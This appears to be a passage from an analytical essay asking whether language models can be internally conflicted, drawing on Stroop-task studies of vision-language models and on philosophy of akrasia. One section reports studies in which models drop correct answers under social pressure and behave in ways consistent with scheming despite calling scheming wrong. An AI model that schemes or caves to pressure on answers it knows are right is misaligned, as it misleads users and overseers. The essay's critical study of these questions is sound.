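Models that accept images can do something closer to the real Stroop task. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*, tested 47 of them on Stroop and similar tasks. Accuracy fell from 85.2% to 56.7% when the cues conflicted, and it fell less in larger models. When a picture of an object carried a misleading label, most models were better at reading the label than at naming the object. But with coloured words, 37 of 43 models were about equally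 good at reading the word and naming its colour. Most models therefore lacked the human imbalance between reading and colour naming that the 1990 model was built to explain.

Wang and colleagues point out that older Stroop models needed hand-built control units, while these models have none. They suggest that control can emerge from ordinary training without a specialised module. But training could have produced such a module, and accuracy scores can't show whether it did.

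### Adaptation in models that see

Hu (2025), in *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether models handle conflict better just after an earlier conflict, as conflict monitoring predicts. Each image showed two colour words, and the model had to name both ink colours in order. In 12 of 13 models, the right answer for an incongruent second word was more probable if the first word was also incongruent. The exception was a 72-billion-parameter model that made no errors in any condition. The two words never shared a colour, so repetition can't explain the result.

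This is only loosely a sequence of trials, because the model receives the whole image before it answers. Hu also acknowledges that a conflict may help a model to understand the task. If the first item is RED in red ink, "red" is the right answer both for reading the word and for naming the ink, but if the item is GREEN in red ink, "red" is right only for naming the ink. That answer is then in the text as a worked example, which could be enough to improve the model's performance on the second word. This explanation is consistent with the one-distribution view.

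Hu then used networks that break the computation of InternVL 3.5 4B's MLPs into individual features. Features for the word RED and for the colour red formed groups that partly overlapped in both early and late layers. This looks like two pathways that share some parts.

Another group of features, in layers 24 and 25, was more active when the first word was incongruent. Removing these features raised the error rate on incongruent second words from 17.5% to 59.2% when the first word was congruent, and from 2.5% to 20.8% when it was incongruent. Errors on congruent words hardly changed.

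These features clearly help the model name the ink when the word disagrees. But Hu selected them by comparing activity after incongruent and congruent first words, so the difference in their activity partly results from that selection. The stability on congruent words is also less informative than it looks, because a model that had switched to reading the word would still name the ink correctly.

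Removing the group of features increased the benefit of an earlier conflict from 15 percentage points to 38, measured by the gap in error rates. Measured by odds, the benefit shrank, but only from a factor of about 8 to about 5.5. If the group were responsible for the adaptation, removing it should have eliminated most of the benefit. The features were also active in many unrelated contexts, and without them the model sometimes wrote "ink" in place of a colour. They seem more like part of what keeps the model on its task than a monitor that detects conflict.

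### Where "conflict" is literal

In the 1990 model, "conflict" is literal in a modest sense. Two processes support responses that can't both occur, and each process weakens the other's response. Researchers can also disconnect either process separately. The 2001 model justifies a stronger use of the word, because its responses inhibit each other and the network calculates the amount of conflict, which then changes what it does next. Neither model requires a person inside the network or a network with its own aims.

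Language models have a task signal, influences that favour incompatible words, and later components that suppress earlier predictions. These are some of the features that justify speaking of conflict in the modest sense. Researchers still have to establish, for each kind of override, how far those influences come from separate processes, and Wang's work on redefined words did not settle this. Nobody has yet shown that language models have conflict in the stronger sense. They could have it without mutual inhibition, but the amount of conflict would itself need to have effects.

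Researchers could test this with Hu's images. After the model answers "red" for GREEN in red ink, they could strengthen or weaken its internal support for "green" without changing the written answer. More support for "green" should make the model better at naming the second colour if it reacts to conflict, but not if the first answer helps only as a worked example.

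## If parts of a model conflict, is the model itself conflicted?

When the colour and word pathways of a Stroop network support different answers, the pathways conflict with each other. This doesn't settle whether the network as a whole is conflicted in the way a person is when they can't decide whether to take a job.

Philosophers separate the two questions with a distinction that Daniel Dennett drew in 1969. *Personal* explanations account for behaviour by what the whole person thinks, wants or does, and *subpersonal* explanations by what the person's parts do. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a person follows directions while one component of working memory rehearses the sounds of the words and another handles the spatial layout.

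Parts of a person often oppose each other without the person being conflicted. The muscles of an arm pull against each other, and psychological processes can conflict too. When someone looks at a photograph of a street, perspective and shading indicate depth, while a comparison of the two eyes' views indicates a flat surface. The viewer sees a photograph and isn't conflicted about it.

*The uses and abuses of the personal/subpersonal distinction* (Drayson, 2012) argues that the distinction applies to explanations, not to states. If so, we can't assume that only a separate, personal kind of mental state can make a person conflicted. We can explain a broken window by the stone that someone threw or by the molecular structure of glass, and both explanations concern the same window. Personal and subpersonal explanations may likewise refer to the same state. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, for example,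 held that to believe something is to stand in a computational relation to an internal representation. If Fodor was right, two opposed internal states could sometimes be two opposed beliefs.

We can't dismiss the opposition between attention heads just because heads are parts, but someone would have to show that their states function as beliefs or aims. One way to check comes from a distinction Stephen Stich drew in 1978, which Drayson explains in *The personal/subpersonal distinction*. Stich contrasted beliefs, which people can use in reasoning and speech, with isolated states such as those that help the visual system find edges. A head's contribution to the logit of "fonder" looks like an isolated state, unless the rest of the model can also use it to reason about the proverb or the instruction.

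### From a conflicted person to parts, and back again

The best-known arguments about divided minds start with a conflicted person and conclude that the person has parts. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates argues from the principle that the same thing cannot do or undergo opposites at the same time, in the same respect and in relation to the same thing. A man who stands still while moving his hands is consistent with this principle because one part of him is at rest and another is in motion. Socrates then considers a thirsty person who refuses to drink. He concludes that the person's soul must contain at least two things, one that pulls towards the drink and one that pulls away from it.

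Plato's argument from conflict to parts doesn't work in reverse. His man with moving hands has one part at rest and another in motion, but he isn't conflicted. We already know that a transformer has parts. To show that opposition between them makes the whole model conflicted, an argument would have to treat the model as a single subject. Brown points out in *The Unity of the Soul in Plato's Republic* that Socrates does this for the soul, which he treats as both many and one.

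In "Paradoxes of Irrationality" (1982), collected in *Problems of Rationality* (2004), the philosopher Donald Davidson, like Plato, explains inner conflict by dividing the mind into parts. He asks how people can act against their own better judgement, which philosophers call *akrasia* or weakness of will. Normally the desire that causes an action is also a reason for it, but in irrational cases a mental state causes something without being a reason for it. This is common between two people. If I hide your car keys because I want company, my wish causes you to stay, but it isn't your reason for staying. Davidson proposes that something similar can happen in one mind if it contains several semi-independent structures of beliefs, desires and memories.

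Each of these structures consists of many connected attitudes that can combine to produce an action. Nobody has shown that the attention heads favouring "fonder" are organised in anything like this way. Davidson also discusses the objection that thoughts and desires belong to whole people, and that dividing the mind fills it with little people who fight. The objection has some force, because if the structures are too independent, the result is two subjects who disagree rather than one who is conflicted.

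A person may not need separate parts to be conflicted. According to *Davidson on Irrationality and Division*, the philosopher John Heil made this objection with the example of someone who insults a student against their better judgement. That person's desire to insult the student may be stronger than the importance they give it.

Having separate parts is not enough to make a model conflicted either. In the Brains Blog's *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*, Zina Ward describes a driver who sets out for a friend's birthday party and heads to work on autopilot. A habit has taken control from deliberation, but the driver is absent-minded, not weak-willed. Many instruction overrides may be like this. In the same discussion, Julia Haas attributes some weakness of will to a habitual system that takes control from a deliberative one, but in those cases the person recognises at the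 time that another action would be better. The habitual system takes control in both kinds of case, so we can't tell them apart just by finding out which system was in control.

### Can an attention head prefer a word?

In 2003 Max Bennett and Peter Hacker objected to all talk of brains or their parts deciding, believing or preferring. Critics of such talk call it the *mereological fallacy*, the mistake of applying to a part a word that makes sense only for the whole, such as calling water's hydrogen and oxygen atoms wet. Bennett and Hacker reserved psychological words for whole living animals, so they would presumably object to calling a language model conflicted as much as to saying that an attention head prefers "fonder".

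Dennett replied that parts of the brain do things so much like guessing and deciding that we can reasonably extend those words to them. Drayson explains that this need not be circular if each part is less intelligent than the whole it helps to explain, and its own parts are less intelligent still. The explanation then eventually reaches parts so simple that we can describe them without psychological words.

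Carrie Figdor went further in 2018 and argued that such uses can be literally true. Scientists have used the same mathematical model to describe decisions by people and by fruit flies, and Figdor takes this as evidence that "decide" refers to the same kind of process in both. One could object that the model captures only part of what "decide" means, since it doesn't show, for example, that a fly can regret its decision.

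Neither Figdor's view nor Bennett and Hacker's implies that the whole model is conflicted. Suppose Figdor is right, and one head literally prefers "fonder" while another literally prefers "heavy". Each preference then belongs to a different head, and the model is no more conflicted than a railway carriage whose passengers want different windows open. If Bennett and Hacker are right, the heads only raise and lower logits, which doesn't make the model conflicted either.

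### What conflict in the whole would require

Three conditions seem reasonable:

1. The same subject has two attitudes that clash, such as an aim to follow the instruction and an aim to complete the proverb.
2. Each attitude can guide what the subject does, and not only in one narrow situation.
3. The subject is in some way sensitive to the clash. It might hesitate, look for a compromise or check its answer.

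The third condition separates conflict from inconsistency. Someone who has promised to be home on Thursday and also agreed to be in Oslo that day has inconsistent plans, but doesn't feel torn until they notice. A conflict signal like the one in Botvinick and colleagues' Stroop model would help a network meet this condition, but not the other two.

How hard the first condition is to meet depends on what makes an attitude belong to the whole subject. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a stricter standard, which requires conscious awareness, and a weaker one, which requires only that the attitude be integrated into behaviour. By the weaker standard, a person who never picks an orange when asked for green fruit believes that oranges are not green, even if they have never thought about it.

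The choice of standard matters for people who sincerely reject racism but sort items in line with racial stereotypes in a psychological test. If an attitude is a person's own only when they have introspective access to it, this bias doesn't count. Under the weaker standard, which doesn't require that access, the bias can count, and the person then has two opposed attitudes. The weaker standard is more useful for language models because there is no agreed test for whether they are conscious.

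### Who would the subject be?

"The model" could refer to the weights, a single forward pass, a conversation or the character that the model portrays.

If a model is conflicted, the conflict is probably not in its weights. The same weights can serve thousands of conversations at once, including one in which the user wants French and another in which the user wants English. They support both kinds of answer, but that doesn't make them conflicted, because nothing in them responds to the difference between the two requests.

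A forward pass calculates one next-token distribution. Influences within the pass can oppose each other, and later layers can respond to what earlier ones added. But the pass produces only one set of probabilities, which leaves very little behaviour for an attitude to guide. A single pass could be at most part of a longer conflict.

The conversation is probably the best candidate for what could be conflicted, because it lasts long enough for a model to state an aim, act on it, notice a problem and change course. But its boundaries are strange, since a user can edit the earlier text or continue the same conversation in two directions, and a developer can switch to a different model halfway through. If the first model writes that the answer should be "heavy" and the second then answers "fonder", it is doubtful that anything has acted against its own judgement.

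The last possibility is that the conflict belongs to the character the model plays. In 2023, Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed thinking of a chatbot as playing a role. On this view, a model can write the words of a conflicted character without being conflicted itself, just as an actor can when playing Hamlet.

They add that the model need not have settled on one character. In a game of twenty questions, for example, it may not choose an object at the start, so if the user regenerates the final answer, the model may name a different object that also fits its earlier replies. Similarly, the Memo Trap prompt might leave some probability on an obedient assistant and some on a person who recites proverbs, which would be uncertainty between two characters, neither of whom is conflicted.

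Post-training makes the assistant character more stable, and if the model can send emails or run code, the character's actions have real effects. So the conflict can still matter even if the analogy with an actor holds. But the character would still have to meet the three conditions, and one wrong word is not enough to meet them.

### Weighing both sides in writing

Suppose a model writes in its reasoning, before it answers, that the saying ends in "fonder", that the user asked for "heavy", and that the instruction should come first. This is better evidence that the model as a whole is conflicted than opposing attention heads are, because both considerations appear in one line of reasoning, each can affect every later step, and the model has detected that they clash.

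Weighing two options does not always involve conflict. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008), someone chooses a week in Paris over a cheaper week in Peoria, and the choice is not puzzling. The model's written reasoning may also imitate human deliberation but have little influence on its answer. Researchers can test for this by deleting or reversing one of the considerations in the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

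A more striking case would be a model that concludes in writing that it should answer "heavy" and then answers "fonder". That looks more like weakness of will than like Ward's absent-minded driver. The philosopher R. M. Hare would not have called it weakness of will even in a person, because he held that people who sincerely judge that they ought to do something will do it if they can. In apparent exceptions, he thought, they either can't do it or are only repeating what other people would call right.

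Hare suggested that someone who acts against what they say they ought to do may only be repeating other people's standards. This is hard to believe about people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes J. L. Austin's example of a diner who takes two portions of an ice cream divided so that everyone gets one. The diner can do this calmly, even though it goes against his principles. But Hare's suggestion is harder to dismiss for a language model, which learned from human text how people talk about what they ought to do.

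### Measuring weakness of will in models

Yang (2025), in *The Seeds of Scheming*, tried to measure akrasia with 132 questions that have short, known answers, such as "What is the capital of France?" Each model first answered the plain question, then a reworded version, the same question after about 250 tokens of filler text, and a version with pressure to answer differently. The pressure could be a remark that many people say London, a misleading multiple-choice option, or a question such as "It's not Paris, is it?" Yang counted only the items the model answered correctly at first.

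Llama 3.1 8B kept its right answer 99% of the time after the filler text, but only 83% to 88% of the time under pressure, depending on the method of choosing tokens. The filler result suggests that distraction did not cause the drop. Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o-mini kept their right answers at least 94% of the time under pressure. All three are small, older models, and Yang calls the measure too simplistic and the questions too easy.

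Donald Davidson defines akrasia as acting intentionally while believing that another action is possible and judging that the other action would be better, all things considered (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Yang's test doesn't establish that the last condition, the judgement, is met. A model that first answers "Paris" and later "London" may no longer treat "Paris" as right when it answers "London". In people this is called *judgement shift*, and Neil Levy suggests in the Brains Blog discussion that it explains some apparent weakness of will.

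The test doesn't require distinct internal processes either. Under a single conditional distribution, a prompt's report that many people say London could alone make "London" more probable.

Yang also asked 11 models whether scheming was, all things considered, the best course of action, and all of them said it was not. Yang contrasts this with an OpenAI study that found behaviour consistent with scheming, and concludes that models know scheming is wrong but do it anyway. But only four of the 11 models were in that study. Also, a general opinion about scheming given in one conversation is not a judgement about a particular action in another.

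### Believing something while judging it unjustified

*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) sets a higher standard. An agent is *epistemically akratic* if it believes something and also believes that its present evidence doesn't justify that belief. In Agolli's example, an agent correctly concludes that a program has a security flaw. A very reliable evaluator then warns that investigations like this one are usually defective. The warning is wrong in this case, but the agent accepts it and still believes the flaw exists.

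Agolli points out that getting contradictory statements from a model with two different prompts would not show this. The agent would have to use its conclusion as a premise in further reasoning and let it guide its actions. Its doubt would also have to affect, for instance, how it reports the conclusion or whether it asks for a check. These requirements are close to the second and third conditions above.

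Agolli then proposes two interventions:

- Keep the warning the same and change an internal signal of how sound the reasoning was. The agent should change whether it keeps its conclusion, but not its assessment of whether the conclusion is justified.
- Keep the signal strong and change the evaluator's record. The agent should change its assessment, but still keep its conclusion.

This tests for distinct processes, which Agolli's main example assumes but the definition of epistemic akrasia does not require, since a single process could in principle produce both attitudes. The two interventions also can't show that both attitudes belong to one agent, because a pair of agents, one that investigates and one that reviews, could pass the test just as easily. Greater independence between the processes strengthens the evidence that there are two attitudes but weakens the evidence that one agent holds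 both. Davidson's semi-independent structures raise the same difficulty. To resolve it, we have to examine how the two attitudes together affect what the agent does next.

Agolli doesn't claim that any current system fits the description. Some of the evidence comes from a study in which a probe separated a model's right answers from its wrong ones with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.74 for asking the model itself and 0.5 for chance. So a model can contain information about its errors that its own assessment doesn't reflect, but this doesn't show that the model uses that information to decide which conclusions to keep after a warning.

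Agolli's practical argument works even if the model as a whole has no attitudes. Imagine 1,000 conclusions that have all received a warning, only 100 of which rest on sound reasoning. One process uses the internal signal and keeps 140 of them, 95 sound and 45 unsound. A second process, without access to that signal, classifies all 1,000 and gets 920 right. Although the second process is more than 90% accurate, letting it veto the first would discard more sound conclusions than unsound ones. It would reject 101 of the 140, and 57 of those are sound. This is true whether the two processes belong to one agent or are separate programs.

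### Stricter and looser standards

Davidson would probably have denied that a language model can be akratic at all. As Marcia Cavell summarises his view in the book's introduction, a computer can represent information, ends or strategies, but this does not entitle us to say that it has them. It would also need a history of engaging with people and with objects in the world. Models that talk to people and operate software have some history of this kind, but it is unclear how much Davidson would have required.

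Dennett's later work offers a looser standard, based on what he called the *intentional stance*. We treat a system as a rational agent and predict what it will do from the beliefs and aims it ought to have. If these predictions are reliable, the system has those beliefs and aims in the only sense that matters. By this standard, a model would be conflicted if we could predict its behaviour better by attributing two opposed aims to it than by attributing one aim or none.

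In Camassa and Shiller's experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 followed an instruction much more often when the required answer was true or expressed a liking for being helpful than when the answers were swapped. Someone who thought the model aimed both to obey and to tell the truth would have expected much of that difference. In the Memo Trap, by contrast, assuming that a model aims to finish proverbs adds little to what can already be predicted from a proverb's frequency.

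Dennett's intentional stance doesn't require distinct processes. Someone taking it would attribute the same aims to a lookup table and a modular machine if their outputs were the same. Critics regard this as a fault, but Dennett's defenders can accept it. People who want to know what happens inside the network will need other evidence, but someone deciding whether to rely on a model may not.

A still more deflationary answer is that calling a model conflicted only means it could easily have answered differently, because the probabilities were close or a small change in wording would have reversed the result. That is often all a user needs to know, but it is too broad as a definition of conflict. A model simulating a coin toss should give heads and tails about 50% each, and nothing conflicts there.
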